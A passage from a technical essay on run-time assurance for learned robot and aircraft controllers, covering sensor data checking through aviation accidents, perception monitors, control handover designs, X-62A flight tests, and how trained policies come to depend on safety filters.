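A bare robot arm is easier to predict than an aircraft in most respects. Manufacturers know the mass of each link and the strength of each motor and brake, and there is no wind. Engineers can measure how far the arm travels during a stop from many positions and speeds, then repeat the measurements as the brakes wear. A threshold that keeps the arm inside a fixed zone should therefore carry over easily from aviation.

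An unknown load makes the stop harder to predict. With the same braking force, the stopping distance is proportional to the moving mass, so a load that increases the mass by 50% also increases the distance by 50%. Designers can always assume the heaviest permitted load, which is simple but causes needless stops when the gripper is empty. Alternatively, they can use an assured force sensor to weigh the load as the arm lifts it, and adjust the threshold to match. Weighing would not reveal whether the load is half-full of liquid that could slosh.

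Contact is a harder case because force can rise very quickly. Suppose a force limit triggers a stop, and the arm moves another 10 millimetres before it comes to rest. This adds 50 newtons against foam with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, but 1,000 newtons against a surface with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre. A stop triggered at the same threshold could be harmless in the first case and break bones in the second. A monitor that waits for contact may therefore act too late, so limiting the arm's speed before it touches anything is usually the better protection.

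The biggest difference from ground collision avoidance is that people, unlike terrain, can move. A person can step towards the arm after the monitor has judged the current state to be safe. No recovery function can guarantee that nobody will touch the robot, so engineers need a bound that the robot can keep without the person's cooperation. For example, they could require the arm to stop before anyone can reach it. The prediction then has to assume how fast a person might approach, and robot standards include this assumed speed when calculating a minimum separation distance.

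Each of these uncertainties calls for a larger margin, and larger margins cause more needless stops. Slowing the arm is often better, because halving its speed halves the distance it covers during the delay and, with the same braking force, cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A robot could work at full speed in an empty cell and slow down when someone comes near or when it picks up an object it has not weighed.

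## Giving the monitor data it can trust

The monitor compares measurements with a threshold, and even if the threshold is well chosen, the measurements can be wrong. False data can hide a real danger or make the monitor take control from a pilot or controller that was doing nothing wrong. To prevent both, ASTM's architecture has the input manager check the data before it reaches the monitor. Airliners run similar checks in their flight control computers, but false data has got past them in several accidents.

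### How the input manager checks a reading

ASTM requires two kinds of check. The first, data conditioning, applies to all unassured data and catches readings that would be invalid whatever the aircraft was doing, such as a voltage outside the sensor's range, a message in the wrong format or a value that is not a number. The input manager may drop the reading, mark it as out of range or replace it with a value within range. Replacing it is the riskiest choice because the obvious error then looks like a plausible reading.

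Dynamic consistency checking applies to all data, including data already assured. ASTM defines it as checking independently measured variables against known models of behaviour. But one of its examples, testing that a compass reading lies between 0° and 360°, is only a range check.

Suppose a drone's magnetometer, an electronic compass, sends its heading as a 32-bit whole number. That format can hold any value up to about 4.3 billion, so a range check is needed to reject a heading of 70,000°. Now suppose the heading jumps from 90° to 140° in half a second. Both values are in range and both messages are correctly formatted. But the drone's gyroscope, which senses rotation by a different physical principle, has measured a steady turn of 4° per second. The heading should therefore be

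90° + (4°/s × 0.5 s) = 92°

The new reading is 48° away from that. If the engineers allow 5° for noise, the input manager rejects it.

A slow error is harder to catch. If the magnetometer drifts by 1° per second, each reading is only half a degree further off than the last and passes the same test, but after a minute the heading is wrong by 60°. The input manager would have to compare the sensors over a longer period or use another source, such as the direction of travel from satellite navigation, although a drone in a crosswind does not travel exactly in the direction it points.

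ASTM also requires the input manager to report the quality of all the data it passes on, including its accuracy and age. A monitor can then widen its margin when a position estimate gets worse. If the monitor checks the unassured function's commands directly, those commands also go through the input manager, and ASTM wants it to preserve their behaviour. A filter that smoothed out a wildly oscillating command would hide the oscillation that the monitor is meant to detect.

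### Qantas Flight 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, many of the spikes arose because the unit labelled the value of one quantity as another. Such messages are correctly formatted, and the unit also marked its air data as valid.

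The flight control computers checked the three angle-of-attack values against each other and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those strayed too far from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike, but not for several spikes in the same signal 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the fault began, such a pattern passed the check, and the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

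The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. By then the pitch-down had thrown almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew had received many warnings before the pitch-down, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls. A second, milder pitch-down came less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted and landed.

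Airbus issued a procedure for crews and then redesigned the algorithm. The air data unit's manufacturer also committed to improving the unit's self-test. The ATSB found no other case of the flaw affecting an aircraft's path in over 28 million flight hours, so its failure rate was within the limit the certification rules set for an event of that severity. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had not revealed the flaw when Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992.

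The fault depended on a time constant in the checking logic, and testing one bad reading at a time would not have found it. Developers of a robot's input manager should therefore inject repeated faults at many intervals, especially those that match the delays in their own code.

### Lufthansa Flight 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a good one

In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing through about 19,500 feet after leaving Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in nearly the same position. The German accident investigator, BFU (2015), reported that the computers kept receiving a value of about 4.5° from them.

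That value was harmless at first, but the angle at which stall protection takes over decreases as an aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound, and by Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2°. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and sensibly disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot off, the protection activated and pitched the nose down. Although the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, the aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. During the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

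The aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet by the time the captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back. The crew then had to hold it more than halfway back to stay level, and found no suitable procedure in their handbook. Technicians on the ground, exchanging text messages with the crew, worked out that two sensors had probably frozen. Almost an hour after the upset, the crew switched off one of the affected air data units. That put the aircraft into alternate law, which disabled the protection, and the autopilot worked again.

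Voting among three sensors relies on them failing independently, but these were the same model, on the same aircraft, in the same cold air. The lift equation provides a better check. Between the upset and the level flight that followed, the aircraft accelerated from Mach 0.675 to Mach 0.79 and descended into denser air. The wing then needed a lift coefficient at least 27% smaller to support the same weight, so the angle of attack should have fallen noticeably, but the two frozen sensors still showed the old value.

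The same kind of fault can also stop a protection from acting. In November 2008, an A320 stalled and crashed into the sea near Perpignan while its crew was testing a protection at low speed. All seven people on board died. The protection no longer had the data it needed. Flight Safety Foundation recounts the French investigators' finding that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors without the crew knowing.

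After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, a temporary measure that EASA made mandatory in December 2014. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) proposed new flight-computer software that could better detect several blocked sensors at once. FAA later required airlines to replace certain sensors. More than four years after the incident, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) ordered another software upgrade to improve detection further.

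A robot's inputs can freeze too. If a camera feed freezes on an image of an empty work area, the monitor will keep receiving that image, correctly formatted, even if someone has since entered. A counter in each frame would expose the fault, provided the camera generates the counter along with the image and the input manager checks that it keeps changing.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor with too much authority

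Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, false angle-of-attack data activated the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS so that the forces on the control column would still meet the certification rules. MCAS set no maximum angle of attack, so it was not envelope protection in the strict sense. It is relevant here because it had automatic authority over the flight path and acted on a measurement that had not been properly checked.

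Each flight control computer used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors for MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's value jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off. An airliner cannot climb normally at that angle, so a plausibility check could have rejected the reading. The Lion Air error was less extreme, but a comparison with the right sensor would have revealed it.

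The pilots could oppose MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual. Another crew had saved the same Lion Air aircraft the day before by cutting electrical power to the trim system, which stopped MCAS. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the load on the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

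Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5° or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault but not which sensor is wrong, so switching MCAS off made sense for an aircraft that can fly without it. A robot with a learned controller should stop when its sensors disagree in this way.

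The limit on how far MCAS can move the tail is as useful as the second sensor, because some false data will get past any set of checks. Engineers can reduce the harm from that data by giving the recovery function no more force, speed or travel than it needs.

### The A320 recall: corruption inside the computer

All of these faults began outside the flight control computers, but the cause may have been inside one when a JetBlue A320 pitched down in October 2025 while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The official record, reproduced by the independent research site NTSB Reports (2025), gives an altitude loss of only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and that the pitch-down probably happened while one elevator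 and aileron computer was taking over from another.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Energetic particles can change a stored bit without damaging the chip. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* quotes EASA's worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement. EASA ordered airlines to fit computers without the problem. Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed modification.

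The NTSB record lists the software design of those computers as a possible contributing factor and describes the investigation as open, so the explanation is provisional. The Australian investigators had also considered a particle strike for Qantas Flight 72 but lacked the evidence to decide.

The recall matters for run-time assurance because the input manager, monitor and switch also run on computers. If a bit changes after the input manager has approved a value, everything downstream will treat the corrupted value as valid. Memory that detects and corrects errors helps, and so does checking a value again just before using it. Robots on the ground receive far less of this radiation than airliners at cruising height, but electrical noise, failing memory and programming errors can also corrupt their data.

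### What a robot needs to know about its surroundings

The quantities in these accidents all describe the aircraft itself, and most aviation monitors need little more than its speed, attitude, height, load and position. Ground collision avoidance also needs terrain data, which it gets from a map made and checked before the flight. Other aircraft are more like people near a robot because they move, but many broadcast their positions.

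People don't broadcast their positions as many aircraft do. A factory could give its workers radio tags, but the system would not detect a visitor without one. A robot's monitor must therefore often locate people in real time using only sensors. For some hazards, it must also identify objects. This may be the largest difference between aviation and robotics, because it makes perception, the hardest part of the robot's job, part of what engineers have to assure.

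Factories already have assured devices that do a small part of this. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts. If something interrupts a beam, the curtain signals the machine to stop. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a plane, measures the distance to whatever it hits, and sends a stop signal if something is inside a zone the installer has drawn. Both devices test themselves continually and send the stop signal if they find a fault.

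| Question | Light curtain | Safety laser scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Has something crossed the boundary? | Yes, if it breaks a beam | Yes, if it enters the scanned plane |
| Is it still inside? | Not once it has passed the beams | Yes, if part of it remains in the plane and in view |
| Is it a person? | No | No |
| Where are the person's hands? | Only while they interrupt the beams | Not if they are above or below the plane |
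| What is the robot holding? | No | No |

Installers make up for some of these blind spots with distance. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, has long used this formula for a horizontal scanning plane:

S = (K × T) + C

S is the minimum distance from the edge of the protected zone to the hazard. K is an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. C allows for a person leaning over the plane and reaching forward, and equals 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the plane's height. If the plane is 0.3 metres above the floor and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, S is 0.8 + 1.08, or about 1.9 metres. The 1.08 metres, more than half of the total, is needed because the scanner can detect a person's legs but not their arms.

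Safety-rated 3D cameras reduce this problem because they can cover a volume instead of a plane, but they still mainly detect that a space is occupied. To let pallets through a light curtain, installers often set it to suspend briefly when extra sensors detect a pallet's pattern of movement. This works only if a person cannot easily produce the same pattern or walk in beside the pallet.

### Monitoring a network that steers by camera

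Many learned controllers do their own perception, and the monitor then has to catch a network that misreads the scene. Aviation's most useful example is taxiing. Collins Aerospace built a design in which a neural network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
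|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up GPS velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | If both of the others are unavailable |

The inertial monitor needs nothing from outside the aircraft, but its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate half a metre out after 10 seconds and 18 metres out after a minute. The vision monitor can correct the satellite monitor's position when the line is visible. But it depends on camera images, as the network does, so glare or dirt might make both wrong at the same time.

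A selector chooses the monitor with the best confidence estimate, and another component orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Collins Aerospace generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that the components match them. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal speed.

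The engineers tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace gave no failure rates, so these runs demonstrate the idea well but are weak evidence of its reliability.

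In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, NASA researchers He and Schumann used a flight simulator to map the conditions in which a similar system's networks failed, then turned the results into rules for a monitor. One network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m. It did well around midday, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway. One rule therefore allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. This rule is crude but easy to assure, because the monitor can check the time instead of detecting shadows.

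They also simulated dirt on the camera lens. The network that performed better overall failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while another was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the less sensitive network when dirt appears in one of those parts, and to an assured fallback if neither network meets the requirements. This could keep a robot working longer, but the case for choosing a network this way rests on tests of that network in simulation, which makes it weaker than a case based on an assured recovery function.

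Some of the other rules rely on the output of the network that the monitor is checking. One forbids the aircraft to be right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds, but the monitor takes both position and heading from the network. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft could roll off the runway without breaking the rule. Other rules catch an output that freezes or jumps about, but an error that changes smoothly could pass those too. He and Schumann also include satellite navigation among the monitor's inputs, but do not treat its measurements as verified. Under ASTM's rules, an input manager would have to check these measurements before the monitor could rely on them.

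### Does the checker need to see as well as the network?

Collins Aerospace questioned its own approach by asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. If only a network can recognise a person in a cluttered room, a monitor that checks its answer seems to need a second, equally capable network.

The monitor can use less accurate data than the controller because its task is simpler. On a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft on the centreline with main wheels 5 metres apart has 20 metres of pavement on each side. A position estimate with a 3-metre error is too inaccurate for good steering, but accurate enough to stop the aircraft well before the edge. On a taxiway 15 metres wide, there are only 5 metres on each side, and the same error uses up most of the margin. A coarse check therefore works when the gap between normal operation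 and danger is much larger than the check's error.

The monitor's sensor also has to fail for different reasons than the controller's. Suppose a learned detector misses one person in 1,000, and so does a simpler sensor. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one person in a million. But if the sensor misses one in ten of the people the detector misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting dark clothing, both will miss one person in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. A laser scanner may therefore add much more protection than a second camera running a different network, even though the scanner cannot recognise objects.

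For robots, I think the reply succeeds in more places than the objection suggests, but not everywhere.

A warehouse robot can treat anything that enters its space as a person and stop. It will sometimes lose time by stopping for a cardboard box, but nobody has to assure a component that tells people from boxes.

A robot that feeds or dresses someone cannot work this way, because a person is always within its reach and a sensor that only detects whether the space is occupied adds nothing. The objection holds for these robots, since the monitor would need to distinguish a mouth from an eye, or a sleeve from an arm. The developer can still limit the arm's speed and force and use a soft spoon so that a mistake in perception does little harm, which protects the person's eye better than a second neural network would.

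## Handing control over and back

When the monitor intervenes, ASTM's architecture completely replaces the unassured function's command to the motors. Other designs correct that command only as far as necessary, or mix it with the recovery function's command. The choice affects how smoothly the machine moves and how much engineers have to verify. It can also change what a robot controller learns in training.

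### Switching, correcting and blending

Call the unassured function's command u_des and the recovery function's command u_b. A full switch sends the machine

u = u_b if the monitor's trigger condition holds, and u = u_des otherwise

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a filter that makes the smallest correction. In its simplest form, the filter looks for the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0

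Here h is the margin inside the safe region, ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under the command u, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, where λ = e^(−βh)

The factor λ is close to 0 far from the limit and reaches 1 at the limit, where the recovery function has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the blend takes effect.

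Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 metres to stop and is 0.5 metres away, so its margin is 0.25 metres. Its learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². With α at 2 per second and β at 4 per metre, the three methods give:

| Method | Command at a margin of 0.25 m | Command at zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full switch | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² |
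| Smallest correction | Brake at 1 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² |
| Blend | Brake at about 0.1 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² |

The switch, the smallest correction and the blend all brake fully at the limit. The switch waits longest before intervening but then acts abruptly. If the controller were already braking at 1.5 m/s², the switch and the smallest correction would both pass that command unchanged, while the blend would increase the braking to about 1.7 m/s². Blending therefore changes some commands that were already safe.

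Singletary and colleagues accepted this because blending is easier to compute. It needs only the margin, while the smallest correction also needs the margin's derivative. If the margin comes from simulating a recovery, finding the derivative means working out how every predicted state would change if the current state changed, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model with many variables.

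Blending the controller's command with the recovery function's works badly when the two point in different directions. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the recovery function steers right, an equal mix sends the machine straight ahead. The recovery function gains control as the margin falls, so the machine should still avoid the obstacle, but it turns later and harder than it would have under either command alone.

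### Verifying a switch or a filter

A full switch is the easiest to verify. While the recovery function is in control, its command reaches the motors unaltered, so engineers can test that function alone and check the trigger condition and the switch separately. Hobbs and colleagues note that supporters of the Simplex architecture favour simple switching logic and planned recoveries because these reduce the work of verification.

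If the system makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe, engineers have to show that the safe region is correct, that every state in it has at least one permitted command, and that the computer will find that command in time. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for cases in which the search finds no answer, so this design may also need a switch. A design that blends commands needs an assured recovery function and an assured prediction. Engineers must also examine how the machine behaves under blended commands that neither source would have produced.

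A full switch is probably the best choice for a first attempt at approving a learned controller, unless an abrupt recovery would be dangerous. A gradual filter might be worth the extra work for a robot that carries hot soup or supports a patient.

A filter is also hard to reconcile with F3269-21. The switch in ASTM's standard passes on exactly one source, so a strict reading rules out a blend of two. A developer could argue that the whole filter is the recovery function. The controller's command would reach the filter through the input manager, and the switch would pass on either the original command or the filter's output. But a recovery function may accept only assured data, and checking a command's range and format doesn't show that it is safe. The developer would therefore need to prove that the filter's output is safe whatever command it receives.

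Hobbs and colleagues think the second edition "opens the door" to alternative filter designs. ASTM also expects users to tailor its architecture and accepts that some applications may need extra components. A filter could therefore be acceptable, but a developer should agree on this interpretation with the assessor before building one.

### Abrupt handovers and rapid switching

ASTM requires designers to prevent adverse transients, the harmful jolts that can occur when control passes from one source to another. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second when the recovery function takes over and commands a speed of zero. Stopping within one 10-millisecond control cycle would require a deceleration of 50 m/s², about five times gravity, and the arm might throw its load. Slowing down evenly over a quarter of a second reduces this to 2 m/s². The arm then travels about 6 centimetres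 before it stops, and the trigger threshold has to allow for that distance.

A jolt can also come from the recovery controller's memory. Many controllers add up past errors to remove small, persistent ones. If such a controller runs in the background while another source moves the machine, its total can grow very large and produce a violent command at takeover. Engineers usually prevent this by continually resetting the total so that the controller's output matches the command in force. They need the same precaution when control goes back.

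At some moments, any sudden recovery is dangerous. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues describe an "interlock monitor" for such cases. Their example is a robot physically connected to another system, where a rapid movement could damage either one. Two robot arms carrying the same table therefore need a coordinated recovery.

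Rapid switching back and forth, known as chattering, happens when the recovery function brings the machine just inside the threshold and the unassured function immediately pushes it out again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment on board. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers prevent it.

The standard remedy for rapid switching is hysteresis, which means using different limits for taking control and giving it back. A monitor might stop a robot 1 metre from a person and return control only once the distance has grown to 1.2 metres. This prevents sensor noise from causing repeated switches, but switching will still recur if the controller keeps heading for the person. If the robot approaches and backs away at 0.5 metres per second, it covers the extra 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds each way, so the cycle repeats every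 0.8 seconds. Designers also need a minimum time in recovery and a limit on the number of attempts to return control.

Chattering can also arise between two recovery functions if separate monitors trigger different ones. ASTM requires an "arbitrator" to choose between conflicting recommendations. Hobbs and colleagues describe a research architecture that handles the most critical violation first, as a pilot would, so it may cross a forbidden boundary to avoid the ground.

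### When control should stay with the recovery function

ASTM requires the monitor to support returning control to the unassured function, but recognises that this may not be "possible or desirable". An unlatched system returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, while a latched system waits for a separate release condition, which may be a person's decision. The F-16 system is latched only until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

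*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a system that never returns control to the main controller after taking it away. At each step, the main controller must supply a sequence of planned commands that ends somewhere the backup controller is known to work. If a simulation confirms the plan, the system applies its first command and stores the rest. If a later plan fails the check, the system carries out the stored one and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently. The main controller can therefore go beyond the backup's normal region as long as it already has a confirmed plan for returning. Losing the main controller permanently after one bad plan would be hard to tolerate in a robot that works around unpredictable people.

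A robot builder could use a less severe rule. If a person walks too close and the arm stops, control can go back once the person has left. The recovery function should keep control until someone has inspected the robot if:

- the cause of the intervention is unknown, or a sensor or computer has failed
- the robot has struck or trapped someone
- the monitor has intervened several times in a short period

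Even after an ordinary stop, the monitor should check the controller's current command before handing control back. If that command would trigger another intervention, the controller is not ready to take over.

### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

Singletary and colleagues' September 2024 flights in VISTA (the X-62A) are the best public evidence on blending in a full-size aircraft. The filter limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g, kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test, and kept it out of a forbidden area in others. Its recovery manoeuvre was a level 180° turn.

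In one test, the pilot flew at the boundary of the forbidden area and then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it, while the filter held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. The aircraft never broke an altitude or area limit.

The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response overshot the command, which the filter had limited. This hardly matters in an experiment, but it would count as a failure under ASTM's rules. A certified version would have to limit the command more tightly or model the aircraft's response more accurately.

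Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down as the blending factor rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the recovery manoeuvre more control, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority. There is much less reason to preserve the authority of an uncertified learned controller.

The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft with no wind and no angle of attack. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed, though the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. As with Flight 587, the danger could come from a quantity that the limits don't cover.

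The filter supervised a human pilot in all of these flights, so they do not show how it would perform with a neural network, which might keep commanding the aircraft toward a limit for hours.

### Machine-learning agents on the same aircraft

Learned controllers had already flown the X-62A in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that different algorithms from four developers had flown the aircraft, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. The controllers had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

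Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) gives the Air Force's account of a learned controller's first dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disengage the learned controller independently, but never had to during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) adds that two pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft and switched between controllers. It reports 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and DARPA's *ACE* describes further flights in 2024.

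Less is public about the automatic limits. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the team put fail-safes in place and the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Kohler gives no figures for the limits. Singletary and colleagues mention "safety trips" in their own tests on the aircraft, so the pilots may not have been the only protection.

These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without a pilot having to take over, but they are weak evidence of how often a pilot would have to. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a takeover in up to 13% of flights. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. A safety pilot also has very little time to react, since an aircraft flying at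 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so much of the protection must have come from planning the encounters carefully.

Other work examines putting an automatic filter between the network and the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed test in which a network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The plan kept several protections outside the filter: simulation of every scenario beforehand, enough space for a safety pilot to recover either aircraft, and human takeover in unforeseen conditions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulated the X-62A flown by a network trained by trial and error, with a filter that made the smallest correction needed. The filter had a proof on a simple model, but it prevented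 violations in this more realistic one only after engineers had tuned it.

### Policies that come to rely on the filter

Training by trial and error adjusts a policy to earn more reward, and a filter that is active during training can distort this process. Suppose a policy commands full thrust towards a docking port, the filter brakes instead, and the spacecraft docks safely. The training algorithm records full thrust as the action that earned the reward, so the policy becomes more likely to command it again.

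For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out how often this happens. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten policies with different random seeds in each configuration, then tested each policy 100 times with run-time assurance on and 100 times with it off. In some configurations, the policy lost a little reward whenever the recovery function intervened.

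The docking results for one common training algorithm, with a monitor that simulated the recovery, were:

| Task | Penalty for interventions? | Success with protection on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that policies sometimes become dependent on run-time assurance, and that this is partly due to chance because policies trained with different random seeds turned out differently. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. On the pendulum, both kinds of policy succeeded every time, with or without run-time assurance.

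A policy can also depend on its monitor even if it succeeds almost as often without it. With a monitor that used a precomputed safe region, the 2D policies trained without a penalty docked 85% of the time with protection on and 83% with it off. With protection on, however, the recovery function was in control for an average of 242 steps out of 349. With it off, the policies broke a speed limit on 155 steps out of 230. Training with the penalty cut both figures to about one step in 700. Developers should therefore report how often the monitor intervenes, as well as whether the robot finishes its task.

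An alternative is to record the corrected action instead of the one the policy chose, so that the algorithm credits the command that was actually carried out. In the same study, one algorithm did worse with this change. Its policies kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with protection, but without it the pendulum fell after an average of 65. Hamilton and colleagues think the corrections kept these policies from exploring enough to improve.

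Training with no filter and a penalty for breaking the limits produced the most consistent policies. This is a good option in simulation, where a crash does no damage. For training on real hardware, where the filter has to stay on, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising the policy when the filter intervenes. They also found that full switching produced better policies in the long run than making the smallest correction, probably because it intervenes later and lets the policy explore more.

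More recent work treats reliance on the run-time assurance filter as useful. The policies in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor, policies without run-time assurance needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as policies with it. Rewarding stability could not replace the filter, because the policy could use the filter's "hard safety floor" to wait longer. In one variant with a fixed waiting time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps.

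A policy's dependence on its safety filter can be a problem even if the filter is always on. As with envelope protection, the more often the policy needs the filter, the more chances the filter has to fail, although in principle an assured filter keeps the machine safe however poor the policy is. Dependence also weakens the policy's test record as evidence of the policy's own safety, since some of the good results may be due to the filter. Testing in simulation with the filter off would show how the policy performs alone.

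### Interventions and unfamiliar situations

Training without a filter avoids dependence, but the filter may later put the robot into situations that never occurred in training. For example, a policy may be trained on recordings of people doing a task that never include an arm halted halfway to a cup. When the policy regains control after such a halt, it may carry on sensibly, repeat the blocked movement or do something unrelated.

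This can also affect robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, especially if they output a short sequence of movements at once. Suppose such a policy plans to reach 20 centimetres forward to a cup and then close the gripper. If a filter halves the arm's speed but leaves the gripper's timing alone, the gripper closes 10 centimetres short of the cup. The next image then shows a closed, empty gripper in front of the cup, while the instruction is still to pick it up. Slowing the whole sequence, including the gripper, would keep the movements in the right order.

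A filter can also hold a robot still at a boundary that does not appear in the camera image. This can happen when the policy directs the arm straight towards a forbidden zone and the smallest correction that keeps the arm out is to stop it. The policy then keeps receiving nearly the same image and may keep issuing the same command. Telling the policy which command the robot actually carried out could help, if the policy was trained with that information.

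Developers can include pauses, slow movements and blocked paths in the training data, with examples of how to continue after each. Before the robot is put into use, they should interrupt the policy at many points in its task, hold the robot for different lengths of time, and record what happens when the policy takes over again. If the policy resumes reliably only from certain positions, the recovery function should move the robot to one of them before handing control back.

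## Building the safety case for the aviation regulator

An applicant who wants approval for a bounded learned controller has to convince a regulator who took no part in designing it. Applicants usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With run-time assurance, most of that argument concerns the monitor and the recovery function. There is no settled answer in aviation on how much the applicant must also prove about the learned controller.

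### What the applicant has to show

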